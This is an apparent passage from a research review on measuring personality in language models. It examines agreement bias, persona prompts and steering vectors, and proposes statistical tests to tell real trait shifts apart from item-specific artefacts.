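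To check for agreement bias, Salecha and colleagues reworded the items so that all were forward-keyed or all were reverse-keyed. Scores moved in the desirable direction both times, by 0.76 points with forward-keyed items and 0.37 points with reverse-keyed ones. Agreement bias alone would have moved them in opposite directions. If the effects of desirability and agreement add up, and agreement affects both wordings equally, desirability accounts for about 0.57 points, the average of the two changes. The models in this study are now several generations old, but the nine that Okada and colleagues tested include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

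### Forward and reverse answers in 56 models

People's bias towards one answer regardless of content usually favours agreement, but in language models it can go either way. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, rephrased classification questions about legal texts for five models. Changing an English question with two named options into a yes-or-no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. Four of the five models also answered "no" more often when asked whether they *disagreed*, where "no" implies agreement. The German and Polish results showed no consistent pattern. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some current models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no". A manipulation could therefore push answers towards "disagree" and mask a trait change, as in the last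 column of the table.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, asked how much of the difference between models is due to such a push. Their measurement model is

answer = midpoint + keying × (trait − midpoint) + bias + error

where the midpoint is that of the answer scale, 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and keying is +1 for forward-keyed and −1 for reverse-keyed items. Averaging over many items removes most of the error. A respondent's mean answer is then trait + bias on forward-keyed items and 2 × midpoint − trait + bias on reverse-keyed ones. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance of the two means across respondents is

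variance of the bias − variance of the trait

The means correlate negatively when respondents differ mostly in the trait and positively when they differ mostly in the bias. If r is the correlation, the bias accounts for (1 + r) / 2 of the variance between respondents.

Fifty-six models, 46 open and 10 proprietary, took the IPIP-NEO-300, a questionnaire with 60 items for each Big Five trait, 40% to 60% of them reverse-keyed. Each model answered every item in a fresh conversation at temperature zero and counted as one respondent. The human data came from 20,993 people.

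| Trait | Correlation across models | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

According to the formula, bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variance between models and 9% to 16% of the variance between people. Models that agreed more with "I worry about things" also tended to agree more with "I keep my cool".

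Five of the models gave the same number to every item, but the correlations stayed between +0.55 and +0.74 after excluding them. Leaving out reverse-keyed items that contain a negation hardly changed the results, so the models were not just misreading "not". Larger open models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones. The proprietary models showed weaker positive correlations, though ten models are too few for firm conclusions.

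The bias also makes scales look more reliable than they are. Across 29 self-report scales and behavioural tasks, including choices between lotteries, the average correlation between a scale's items fell as the share of reverse-keyed items rose (r = −0.95 for models, −0.41 for people). On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, Cronbach's alpha for the models was between 0.85 and 0.96, which researchers would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. The items were hardly related on balanced scales.

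Three features of the design limit what we can conclude about experiments. The bias share is a ratio, so it can be high because models barely differ in the trait, even if their bias is modest. For agreeableness and conscientiousness, the typical proprietary model had about as much bias as the typical person. Meyer and colleagues note that their decomposition counts desirability as trait variance, so even the 10% to 19% left for the trait may be an overestimate. They tested each model only in its default state, without persona prompts or steering. A persona prompt could still move forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers in opposite directions in a model whose default answers mostly reflect bias. Computing the same two averages on the shifts within that model would test this.

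The bias term can also reflect what the items say, not just a habit of picking high or low numbers. A model that declines to claim a human inner life might disagree with both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", and the decomposition would count those answers as bias. This can't explain the results for lottery choices, but it may matter on personality questionnaires.

### A shared component across 45 questionnaires

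*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this possibility. The researchers gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, emotion, values, well-being and other subjects, one item per request. They reduced each questionnaire to a single score, weighting its items by their loadings on its first factor or component, and then looked for components common to the 45 scores. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance in these scores between models, and the second explained 12.0%. The first component's share of the variance in single answers could be much lower, because the questionnaire scores leave out whatever each questionnaire's first factor did not capture.

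Three raters who did not know the hypothesis judged 300 of the items. Models high on the component tended to agree more with items about inner life and less with socially desirable ones. The six properties the raters judged explained 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items related to the component. None of the six measured a general tendency to agree. Seven of the ten items with the strongest negative relation come from the BIS/BAS scales, which usually code "very true for me" as 1. If the study kept that coding, high-scoring models agreed with these items too, and a general tendency to agree could be part of the component.

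When Plisiecki and colleagues also asked the models to answer as a typical human, the variance between models on a typical item fell by about 61%. For "I think that most people like some aspects of my personality", the variance was 18 times as large under the neutral prompt as under this one. Items whose variance shrank most also tended to lose more of their loading on the questionnaire's main factor, although the relation was weak (a rank correlation of −0.22 across 1,292 items).

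A smaller spread in the trait can change standardised loadings even when metric invariance holds, so a difference in those loadings between prompts doesn't show that it fails. Take two items with loadings of 0.8 and 0.4 and an answer variance of 1, and suppose that the prompt cuts the variance of the trait to a quarter and changes nothing else. The first item's variance falls by 48% and its standardised loading from 0.80 to 0.55. The second item's variance falls by 12% and its standardised loading from 0.40 to 0.21. The item with the larger fall in variance also has the larger drop in standardised loading, although the loadings in scale points are the same under both prompts.

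The study can't distinguish between the two explanations, because it estimated loadings separately for each prompt, often on standardised answers and with fewer models than items. It does rule out using standardised loadings from a neutral prompt to judge the shifts under a prompt that tells the model whom to imitate. An experimenter would have to estimate loadings in scale points under both prompts, test whether their ratios agree, and check that the trait still varies under the second prompt.

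Like Meyer and colleagues, Plisiecki and colleagues compared models and did not try to raise or lower a trait. The change of prompt altered whose answers the models gave, but did not make that person more extraverted or anxious. So neither study shows how much of the shift caused by a personality prompt or a steering vector would be response style, and a steering vector may itself push answers towards "yes".

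## Persona prompts as the manipulation

Persona prompts can greatly change a language model's personality scores, as Gregory Serapio-García, Mustafa Safdari and colleagues showed in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, whose peer-reviewed version is *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. They assembled 104 adjectives that mark a high or low level of a Big Five trait, such as "talkative" and "silent" for extraversion, and added qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" to describe nine levels of each trait. They then combined each of the 45 trait descriptions with 50 short biographies to create 2,250 simulated respondents. One respondent, for example, might be an extremely talkative person who likes to remodel homes. Each respondent answered the 300-item IPIP-NEO, with a separate model call for each item.

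In 11 of 12 models, the rank correlation between the prompted level and the score averaged at least 0.80. The largest change was in Google's Flan-PaLM 540B, whose median score rose by 3.67 of a possible 4 points between the lowest and highest levels. The smallest was 0.78 points, in Mistral 7B Instruct. Scores on untargeted traits moved much less, although conscientiousness and neuroticism were less stable than the others.

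The prompt can't have changed Flan-PaLM's answers through only a handful of items. Each trait has 60 items, and with an average change of 3.67, only about five of them could have stayed the same. The result doesn't show whether items changed in proportion to their loadings, though, because nearly all the answers ended at the top or bottom of the scale, where ceiling effects hide the influence of the loadings.

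The prompts also changed what the models wrote. Four models composed social media posts as the same 2,250 respondents, and software rated the personality expressed in each post. The prompted level correlated with these ratings at 0.68 to 0.82 on average, depending on the model. This is better evidence for a general change than the questionnaire scores, but the software bases its ratings on language, and a model can reuse the adjectives from its prompt in its posts.

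*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) put persona prompts before the questions of safety benchmarks, after using the IPIP-NEO to check that the prompts worked on the models tested. A check on total scores can confirm that a prompt changed the answers, but to draw conclusions about how low agreeableness, for example, affects safety, researchers also need to know that the prompt changed agreeableness and not much else.

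### Several changes in one prompt

A language model processes the persona, the instructions and the questionnaire item as one text, so a persona prompt is not separate from the questionnaire in the way that a drug given to a patient is. *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) describes the prompt and the model's weights as both the measuring instrument and the respondent. A sentence that describes an extravert can therefore affect the answers in several ways at once.

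A persona prompt changes the trait that the model portrays, as intended, but may change the rest of the character too. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave models 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked them to describe the person behind each one. When the researchers altered the answers to give the highest possible score on psychoticism (Hans Eysenck's name for a tendency to be impulsive, unconventional and cold), the share of GPT-4o's characters who were non-binary rose from 29% to 89%, and the share with progressive politics rose from 35% to 98%. GPT-3.5 hardly changed the characters' gender, but its share of progressives rose from 16% to 39%. A persona prompt works in the opposite direction, from a character to questionnaire answers. If the same associations operate in that direction, a prompt about one trait could shift answers to the IPIP-NEO's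 items on voting because the character's politics changed.

A prompt can also change how the model interprets an item. For an average character, "I am always prepared" is about being organised. If the prompt describes somebody anxious, the model might interpret it as being about expecting disaster. Answers to the item would then depend more on anxiety, and its loading on conscientiousness would fall.

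A model can also use the answer scale differently from people. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared a model's answers about PCs and mobile devices with people's. Among 25 personas described as not having used the internet in the past month, 17% of the answers about PCs were in the lowest category and 75% in the second lowest. Among 374 people who reported the same, 78% of the answers were in the lowest. The model gave low answers, as the persona implied, but usually not the lowest. A prompt that lowers a trait would run into a floor at 2 instead of 1.

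Strong wording could have the opposite effect. The trait-shaping prompts include the word "very", and so do answer options such as "very accurate" and "very inaccurate". If a model carries this emphasis into its answers, they would move toward both ends of the scale. An item averaging 3.5 would rise and one averaging 2.5 would fall, whatever trait they measure.

Finally, a prompt can change what the model infers about the tester's aims. The questionnaire alone gives some information about this, as Salecha and colleagues found when they gave models more questions at a time. A trait prompt gives much more, because it names the trait that the questionnaire measures. *AIPsychoBench* reports that even prefixes meant only to raise the response rate inevitably introduce their own biases.

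Words that appear in both the prompt and an item are another source of direct effects. For example, the extraversion list includes "talkative", and the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI) includes the item "I see myself as someone who is talkative". Serapio-García and colleagues tested their trait prompts on the IPIP-NEO, but repeating the experiment with the BFI would introduce this overlap.

### The test, step by step

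The following procedure combines the methods of the earlier sections. It assumes a questionnaire with both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, and a trait prompt mild enough to keep most answers away from the ends of the response scale.

1. Write several hundred background personas that do not mention the trait. Assign each at random to the trait prompt or to a neutral prompt of the same length and form, such as a sentence about where the character grew up. Without the neutral sentence, the two arms would also differ in whether the persona had an extra sentence at all. Ask every item in a separate call.
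2. Estimate the loadings from the neutral arm alone, so that they are not circular, and check that the trait varies between the personas.
3. Calculate each item's ratio of shift to loading and test the ratios with T0.
4. Fit the MIMIC model, with a factor for the agreement style. Choose the anchor items beforehand, from items that share no important words with the prompt.
5. Fit the one-factor model in both arms and test whether the loadings are equal, then whether the intercepts are.
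6. Repeat the experiment with at least two reworded trait prompts that have no content words in common. Together with the neutral prompt, they also supply the conditions that T1 needs.
7. Give the same personas a second inventory that measures the trait with different and preferably less obvious items. Predict their shifts before looking at them.

The last step requires the loadings of the new items on the trait that the first scale measures. The researcher can estimate them by analyzing both scales jointly in the neutral arm.

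Giving both prompts to every persona is much more efficient than random assignment. If a persona's answers to an item under the two prompts correlate at 0.8, 500 personas that receive both prompts give as precise an estimate of the shift as 5,000 personas split between the two. However, the standard comparison in step 5 assumes different respondents in the two arms, so the researcher has to treat the prompts as two occasions on which the same respondents answered, as Olaru and colleagues did with the questionnaires before and after coaching.

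A strong prompt can make step 5 impossible. If "extremely extraverted" overrides everything in the biographies, all the personas in the trait arm will give nearly the same answers, with too little variation to estimate loadings. This is another reason to prefer "a bit extraverted".

### What each explanation predicts

| What the prompt changes | Ratios and MIMIC model | Loadings and intercepts in the two arms | Reworded prompt | Second inventory |
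|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the portrayed trait | Equal ratios, no direct effects | Both equal | Proportional shifts again, perhaps of another size | Items shift as their loadings predict |
| Answers to items that share its words | High ratios and direct effects for those items | Equal loadings, unequal intercepts | Direct effects vanish or move to other items | Little or no shift |
| Agreement with any statement | Ratios of opposite sign for forward- and reverse-keyed items, a style effect | Equal loadings, unequal intercepts | The push may remain | The same push on every item |
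| The reading of some items | Unequal ratios for those items | Unequal loadings | Depends on whether the new words suggest the same reading | No general prediction |
| Answers to items that the model recognises as being about the trait | Equal ratios if the more obvious items also have the higher loadings | Possibly both equal | The same pattern | Less obvious items shift less than predicted |

To apply step 6 to the running example, suppose a prompt that begins "You love parties" has the effects of manipulation B, which mostly moved the item about parties. With the other four items as anchors, the trait change was 0.17 and the direct effect on that item was 0.97. The researcher then tries "You find company energising", and the five items shift by 0.14, 0.12, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.07. All five ratios are about 0.17. The estimated trait change is the same but the direct effect is gone, so most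 of the first prompt's effect on the total score came from the word "parties".

Separating the first explanation from the last is harder. If the model recognises some items as being about extraversion and answers those as an extravert would, the shifts can be proportional to the items' loadings, because the items most obviously about extraversion are likely to have the highest loadings. Rewording the prompt would not help, since the items stay the same. Only the less obvious items in step 7 would distinguish the two explanations.

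This last case is a failure for most people who use persona prompts, even though the model answered as an extravert when asked to. They want the character to behave like an extravert in situations that do not resemble a questionnaire, and a model that responds to recognisable items will not necessarily do that. The failure might not matter to a researcher who wants simulated survey answers.

### How close existing studies come

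Searches of preprints for measurement invariance and differential item functioning found no study that applies these methods to one model's answers with and without a trait prompt. Such a study may exist, because the searches did not cover every journal or include the term "MIMIC model".

The gap may exist partly because factor models have often fitted the data badly. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), none of the language models' answers acceptably fitted any model of human personality, so the researchers could not compare parameters between groups. That result concerns older language models. Also, a persona test needs only a factor that accounts for the model's own answers in the neutral arm, even if that factor doesn't resemble a human one.

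*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) calls factor analysis and invariance tests "trivial and irrelevant" as indicators of how well a model simulates personality, partly because human populations often fail them too. This is a reasonable objection to using fit to show that a model has a human-like psychology. It is weaker here because the test compares the same model under two prompts, so a failure shows what the prompt did.

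#### Trait prompts on fixed personas

*MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the design in step 1. The study added a sentence or two about one of 15 psychological problems, such as depression or obsessiveness, to 100 background personas. The addition for each problem had three versions, describing its opposite, a weak form or a strong form. The models answered true or false to statements from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a clinical questionnaire, once for each persona without an addition and once for each addition. Each statement was sent in a separate call.

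Strong descriptions moved the large instruction-tuned models' scores in the expected direction in 98% to 100% of cases, and descriptions of the opposite did so in 95% to 97%. Vasiliuk and colleagues take this as evidence that the scales measure what they should in language models. However, a case counts as correct if the scale score moves at all in the right direction, and one changed answer is enough for that, so Manipulation B would score 100%. The paper's strong description of obsessiveness mentions compulsions "such as counting and saving unimportant things", so a statement about counting things would be a poor anchor.

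The answers from this design would be enough for steps 2 to 5, since the same personas answered with and without the trait description. True-or-false answers would require an item response model instead of a linear one, and 100 personas would give rather noisy loadings.

Serapio-García and colleagues also have both arms. In a separate experiment, they ran the IPIP-NEO with the same 50 biographies but no trait adjectives, and published the data. They presented each biography in 25 forms that differed in instructions and answer options (1 to 5 in one form, A to E in another). Loadings computed from all 1,250 respondents would mix differences between biographies with differences between formats. Averaging over the 25 forms first would solve this but leave only 50 respondents, and a correlation between two unrelated items would then have a standard error of about 0.14.

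#### Shifts compared with item discrimination

*LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) comes close to step 3. It told models to answer reading tests as students of different proficiency. An item's discrimination is how well it separates strong human readers from weak ones, and it plays the same role as a loading. If the prompts had changed one reading ability, answers to the items with high discrimination should have tended to change most.

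The prompts changed answers, with the personas disagreeing in 23% of comparisons for the typical item. But how much the prompts changed answers to an item was unrelated to the item's discrimination among people (rank correlation −0.04, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.04). When the researchers treated the four prompts (three personas and none) of a single model as the respondents, the resulting discrimination values were also unrelated to the human ones, with an average correlation of −0.01. When the respondents were instead one randomly chosen prompt from each model, the correlation was 0.21. Differences between models apparently resembled differences in reading ability to some extent, but those between prompts did not.

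This is the most direct evidence against a persona prompt working through one trait, but it has limits. The loadings came from people's answers, and a model's answers might have different ones. The prompts were generic and the temperature was zero, and a prompt that described in detail what a weak reader gets wrong might do better. How much the answers to an item change with ability also depends on the item's difficulty, so even a perfect simulation would not give a correlation of 1.

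#### Simulated men and women

Studies of simulated demographic groups come closer to testing invariance across persona prompts. In *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini answer four questionnaires, each as about 300 British adults described by age, gender and usually ethnicity. They then tested invariance between the simulated men and women, so the manipulation was in effect the word for the character's gender. The table shows the CFI at each step.

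| Questionnaire | Same pattern (configural) | Equal loadings (metric) | Equal intercepts (scalar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing climate change, 15 items | 0.827 | about 0.82 | 0.640 |
| Confidence with information technology, 25 items | 0.954 | 0.953 | 0.932 |
| Shame and guilt about using AI, 9 items | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| Anxiety about AI, 13 items | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.967 |

For the second questionnaire, Cipriani and colleagues count their hypothesis of invariance between men and women as supported, while noting that the evidence for equal intercepts is limited. It fails by their own rule, which accepts a step only if the CFI falls by no more than 0.010, because requiring equal intercepts lowered the CFI by 0.021. Equal loadings with unequal intercepts are the pattern that direct effects produce. Describing a character as a woman changed answers to some items by more or less than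 a change in the questionnaire's factors can explain. The simulated men and women may also have differed in age, because the characters copied the ages of real participants. Running each character twice with only the gender changed would remove that doubt.

The climate questionnaire failed more clearly, but its factor model fitted badly from the start, which makes the later steps hard to interpret. The two questionnaires on AI passed every step. Cipriani and colleagues had developed both by factor-analysing GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers, so they had probably removed items that the model answered oddly. A questionnaire can also pass easily if gender hardly affects the answers.

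GPT-4o-mini answered each questionnaire in one call, so a direct effect on one answer could have influenced later answers. Cipriani and colleagues averaged the answers to three wordings of the prompt, which reduces noise but makes it impossible to tell whether the intercepts differed under all three.

*Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, a conference paper from April 2026, had GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude answer the CES-D, a depression questionnaire, as demographically different people, and examined individual items. Some items functioned differently for simulated men and women, but the pattern did not match human data. Further analysis suggested that the differences came more from sampling variation than from the wording of the items. The published abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is only weak evidence that a persona's gender can have item-specific effects. If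 sampling variation is the main cause, repeating the experiment should flag different items.

#### Personas against wording and option symbols

Schwager and colleagues used a crossed design that is relevant to step 6. They tested 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the BFI and on a questionnaire about dark personality traits. They chose five personas from a public dataset, then wrote or collected five equivalent versions of each persona description, the task instruction, each item and the answer symbols (such as 1 to 5, A to E or I to V). They gave every model all 625 combinations for each persona and item.

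They calculated the probability of every answer under each prompt, then compared pairs of prompts using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of scale points that probability has to move to turn one set of probabilities into the other. On the BFI, two prompts with the same meaning gave answers that differed by 0.50 points on average in the most stable model and by 1.05 in the least stable. By comparison, Manipulation A moved its items by 0.30 points on average.

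The task instruction and the answer symbols mostly mattered more than the wording of the persona or the item. Schwager and colleagues also calculated what share of the explained variation came from the four irrelevant components:

artefact share = irrelevant components / (irrelevant components + personas)

Even in the largest models, some items had an artefact share above 50%, which means that the four irrelevant components together contributed more than the personas. This is a demanding threshold for the personas, because the share would be 80% if all five components contributed equally. Each irrelevant component could therefore still matter less than the personas when the share is above 50%.

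The design provides little evidence of how strong trait prompts are, because the five personas were not written to differ in personality. The adjectives of Serapio-García and colleagues would surely have produced a larger persona effect. A large instruction effect does not by itself bias a persona experiment, because both arms use the same instruction and its effect cancels in the difference between them. But much of the variation in Schwager and colleagues' data came from interactions between components, so the same trait prompt could have different effects with different instructions. A researcher who reports direct effects should therefore check that they appear on the same items when the options run from A to E instead of 1 to 5.

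#### Items that give fewer clues

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) report an experiment relevant to step 7. They suspected that models answer a questionnaire consistently because it is obvious what the items measure. They rewrote all 84 items of the BFI and the PVQ-40, a values questionnaire, to make this less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". Eight open models answered both versions.

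To measure consistency, Song and colleagues calculated what share of the variation in a model's answers depends on which trait an item belongs to. Random trait labels would give 0.09 for the BFI and 0.23 for the PVQ-40.

| Questionnaire | Original items | Rewritten items | Models that became less consistent | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFI, 44 items | 0.492 | 0.241 | 8 of 8 | 0.004 |
| PVQ-40, 40 items | 0.526 | 0.432 | 5 of 8 | 0.078 |

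About half the consistency disappeared for the BFI. The models could still identify the trait behind many of the rewritten items, so the experiment may understate how much they rely on such clues. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to strengthen that reliance. In four pairs of models with and without this training, it raised the consistency of answers to the original PVQ-40 from 0.417 to 0.613, but consistency on the rewritten items stayed at about 0.45.

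However, the rewriting changed more than the clues. People prolong conversations for many reasons besides extraversion, such as politeness or having nothing else to do, so the new items could also have lower loadings in people. This matters because the persona test allows for low loadings by dividing each shift by the item's loading in the neutral arm. Song and colleagues measured one profile per model, with no trait prompt, so their result shows that obvious wording makes answers more consistent, but not that it makes a prompt's effects larger. Running the trait prompt on both versions of the BFI would test that directly.

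Researchers used prompts to test whether a persona's effect carries over from questionnaires to ordinary conversation. They prompted seven models to take on demographic roles, such as an older person or someone left-wing. They then compared the resulting changes in ten values with the differences between the same groups in the European Social Survey, using a similarity measure that is 1 for the same pattern and 0 for unrelated ones. On the PVQ-40 questionnaire, the similarity averaged 0.60. For the conversation test, they calculated how likely the models were to give each of several prepared responses to real users' questions. People had previously linked these responses to particular values. The similarity in this test was −0.03.

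Human participants tended to identify with the prepared responses that matched their own questionnaire profile, so those responses do carry information about values. The personas changed the models' answers to recognisable questions in a human-like way but did not make the models favour the corresponding responses elsewhere. The persona prompts named a demographic group and left the model to infer the values, which is harder than following an adjective. That may explain why the trait prompts of Serapio-García and colleagues did affect social media posts.

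## Steering vectors as the manipulation

A persona prompt adds words to the model's input, and those words can resemble an item or reveal what the experimenter is measuring. With a steering vector, the experimenter changes only the model's activations, so the model reads the same item in both conditions. This looks much more like raising the trait itself, but that depends on what the vector contains.

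### Building a trait vector

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a list of hundreds or thousands of activations. To make an extraversion vector, a researcher picks one layer, records its activations for several hundred statements that an extravert might make, and averages them. The researcher does the same for statements that an introvert might make, and takes half the difference:

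v = (average for extraverted statements − average for introverted statements) / 2

While the model answers a question, the researcher adds the vector at the same layer, multiplied by a strength α:

new activations = old activations + α × v

Suppose a layer had only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) for the extraverted statements and (1, 2) for the introverted ones. The vector would be half the difference, (1, −0.5). Adding it to the midpoint (2, 1.5) with a strength of 1 gives the extraverted average, and adding it with a strength of −1 gives the introverted average.

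Blas and colleagues followed this recipe for the Big Five in 14 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To get the statements, they asked Llama 3.1 8B to speak as someone who had the trait or lacked it, and kept only those that were fluent and dissimilar. They then raised α in whole-number steps until the answers stopped being fluent. The strongest effects can occur at large α. For Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, the best α for raising openness was 8, which moves the activations by four times the distance between the two averages.

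### What a vector carries besides the trait

A vector has some advantages over a prompt. It does not name the trait in the text, and the experimenter can add exactly the same numbers before every item and reverse the vector by changing its sign. But a model has no single activation for extraversion that the experimenter could increase, and the vector includes every average difference between the two sets of statements, whether or not it relates to the trait.

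Suppose 30% of the extraverted statements mention parties and 2% of the introverted ones do. If mentioning parties changes the activations by some amount, the vector contains 14% of that change, because (0.30 − 0.02) / 2 = 0.14. Steering with it could directly raise the answer to "I talk to a lot of different people at parties", much as the word "parties" in a persona prompt could. The vector can pick up tone and subject matter in the same way. When Blas and colleagues added a sadism vector while Llama 3.1 8B was writing an essay on *Finding Nemo*, the essay described Nemo's father as someone who "revels in the fear of his captive audience".

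A steering vector can also reflect the difference between "yes" and "no". Blas and colleagues tried a second way of recording activations, in which they asked the model whether a statement described it and wrote "Yes" or "No" as its answer. A simple classifier trained on these activations perfectly separated the trait side from the opposite side in every model, layer and trait they checked, compared with 0.60% of cases when they used activations from the statements alone. They attribute the perfect separation to the meanings of "Yes" and "No", so vectors from such activations may mostly point from "no" to "yes".

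The six kinds of vector they compared performed differently on the IPIP-NEO-120, a 120-item Big Five questionnaire, than on tests in which the models wrote short replies to described situations. The table shows how often each kind had the strongest effect, with ties counting as wins.

| Vector | Questionnaire | Written replies |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, from statements | 47.3% | 89.5% |
| Mean difference, from "Yes" and "No" answers | 28.6% | 1.2% |
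| Four classifier-based vectors, from "Yes" and "No" answers | 19.1% to 27.7% | 0.5% to 2.1% |

The "Yes" and "No" vectors were fairly competitive when the model had to pick an answer option, but almost never the best when it wrote freely. This fits the idea that they mainly changed how the model answers questionnaires, but doesn't prove it, because a count of wins doesn't measure the size of the effects. A pure push towards "yes" would also partly cancel out in the total score, because some items are reverse-keyed. The average shifts on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items would show how much of the effect was agreement.

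An experimenter can remove most of the general tendency to answer "Yes" from such a vector by balancing the examples used to build it. The extraverted side should contain as many "No" answers to introverted statements as "Yes" answers to extraverted ones, and the other side should contain as many "Yes" answers to introverted statements as "No" answers to extraverted ones.

Matched texts also help control for subject matter. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) wrote 500 pairs of reactions for each Big Five trait, each pair containing a high-trait and a low-trait reaction to the same situation. Instead of averaging the activations, they searched them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The feature they chose for conscientiousness was active in 316 more high-trait than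 low-trait reactions, and in 329 more after they reworded the pairs. For neuroticism, the gap fell from 274 to 151, so almost half of it seems to have depended on the original wording.

### Why several strengths of one vector prove little

T1, the test without loadings, misses direct effects when its conditions are different doses of the same manipulation. There is a short proof of this for a steering vector applied at several strengths.

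For a small push, let g_j list how much the expected answer to item j changes when each activation rises by one unit. Adding α × v changes the answer by about α times the sum of the products of the two lists, entry by entry. Call that sum s_j, the item's sensitivity to the vector. The shift of item j at strength α_k is then

shift_jk = s_j × α_k

The table of shifts therefore has rank one, which is all that T1 tests. The proof doesn't use the loadings, so the s_j can be any numbers. For example, a vector that moves only the item about parties passes T1 however many strengths are tested. The response can also be curved, because the table still has rank one if α_k is replaced by any function of α_k that is the same for all items.

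When T1 rejects for a single vector, this shows only that the items' responses follow differently shaped curves as strength increases, for example because one item reached its ceiling first.

Steering at several strengths is still useful for finding where the response stops being linear and for estimating each s_j more precisely within the linear range. A researcher who has estimated loadings from unsteered answers can then use T0 to check whether the s_j are proportional to those loadings.

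### Using different manipulations

Making vectors from different texts can create better conditions for T1. In the running example, suppose vector P comes from statements that often mention parties, and vector Q comes from extraverted statements that never do. Both raise the trait by 0.5 at strength 1, but P also adds 0.50 directly to item 1.

| Item | Loading | P at strength 1 | P at strength 2 | Q at strength 1 |
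|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Doubling the strength of P doubles every shift, so T1 is zero when the conditions are a control and the two strengths of P. If Q replaces the second strength, item 1 shifts 2.25 times as far under P as under Q, while the other items shift equally far under both. With 200 respondents per condition and the same simplifying assumptions as before, T1 is then about 11 on 4 degrees of freedom, just above the 5% threshold. T0 would be about 37 for P alone.

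The share of the table that a rank-one pattern can explain is misleading here, though a researcher might prefer that measure, particularly with answer probabilities, which have no sampling noise. The best rank-one pattern for P and Q accounts for 97% of the sum of squared shifts, but more than half of P's effect on item 1 bypasses the trait.

The manipulations also have to differ in their likely faults. Two vectors that point in almost the same direction amount to two strengths of one vector. If the same generator wrote both sets of statements from similar instructions, P and Q may both contain the parties, and T1 can pass again. A vector and a persona prompt make a better pair, because a prompt's typical fault is shared wording, while a vector's is more likely to be tone or a push towards "yes". If both moved the items in the same proportions, a common trait would be a good explanation,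 especially if the prompt used different words from the statements behind the vector.

### Steering a model that already has a persona

The background personas that T0 relies on may stop a vector from working.

Frising and Balcells ran into this problem with Llama 3.3 70B. To make their steering vectors, they had the model answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano, and explain every answer. They turned the explanations into character descriptions and recorded the model's activations while it answered general questions in line with each description. They then used regression to find the direction that best predicted the character's trait score.

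When the model had to pick five of ten statements, increasing the strength of a steering vector, built from activations averaged over the input, moved its choices from introverted to extraverted. When the researchers added a description of an extraverted character to the prompt, the model chose extraverted statements at every strength. They could not steer harder because the answers turned into gibberish above a strength of 0.4 in their units. They conclude that steering reliably changes forced choices and ratings on an agreement scale, but that explicit personality cues in the prompt easily override it.

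The result is less discouraging for T0 than it sounds, because the description was made of explanations of answers to extraversion items and so told the model almost exactly how to respond. Background personas that don't mention the trait may let the vector change the answers more. Prompts and vectors can also reinforce each other. When Blas and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate written replies, vectors beat trait prompts in 11 of 14 models, by 3.6% to 16.4%, and the combination beat both in 13, though the prompt and the vector pushed in the same direction. The two studies also steered differently. Frising and Balcells added the vector at the last input token in every layer, while Blas and colleagues added it throughout the answer in one layer. An experimenter would have to check with a few personas that the vector still changes the answers before running several hundred.

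Five of the ten statements came from the questionnaire that the characters had answered, so the vector derives partly from text about those statements, and they would be poor anchor items. The other five were new, and comparing the two halves would be a simple check on direct effects. The forced choice doesn't suit a factor model, because choosing one statement leaves less room for another. The 406 characters' answers to the full questionnaire are more useful. Frising and Balcells have published their data, and the answers could supply loadings for this model, although it gave them without steering.

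If personas do block the vector, T1 is still possible because it requires only average answers. The researcher can apply several vectors to a model without a persona and reword the instructions to see how stable the shifts are.

### Smooth control and side effects on other traits

Blas and colleagues examined how scores change with steering strength in the 13 models that responded well to steering. For each trait and direction, they took ten evenly spaced strengths, from zero to the strength with the largest effect. Of the 130 resulting series for the steered trait, 89% were close to a straight line (R² of at least 0.85), and 48% had an R² of at least 0.95. They describe the vectors as reliable control knobs.

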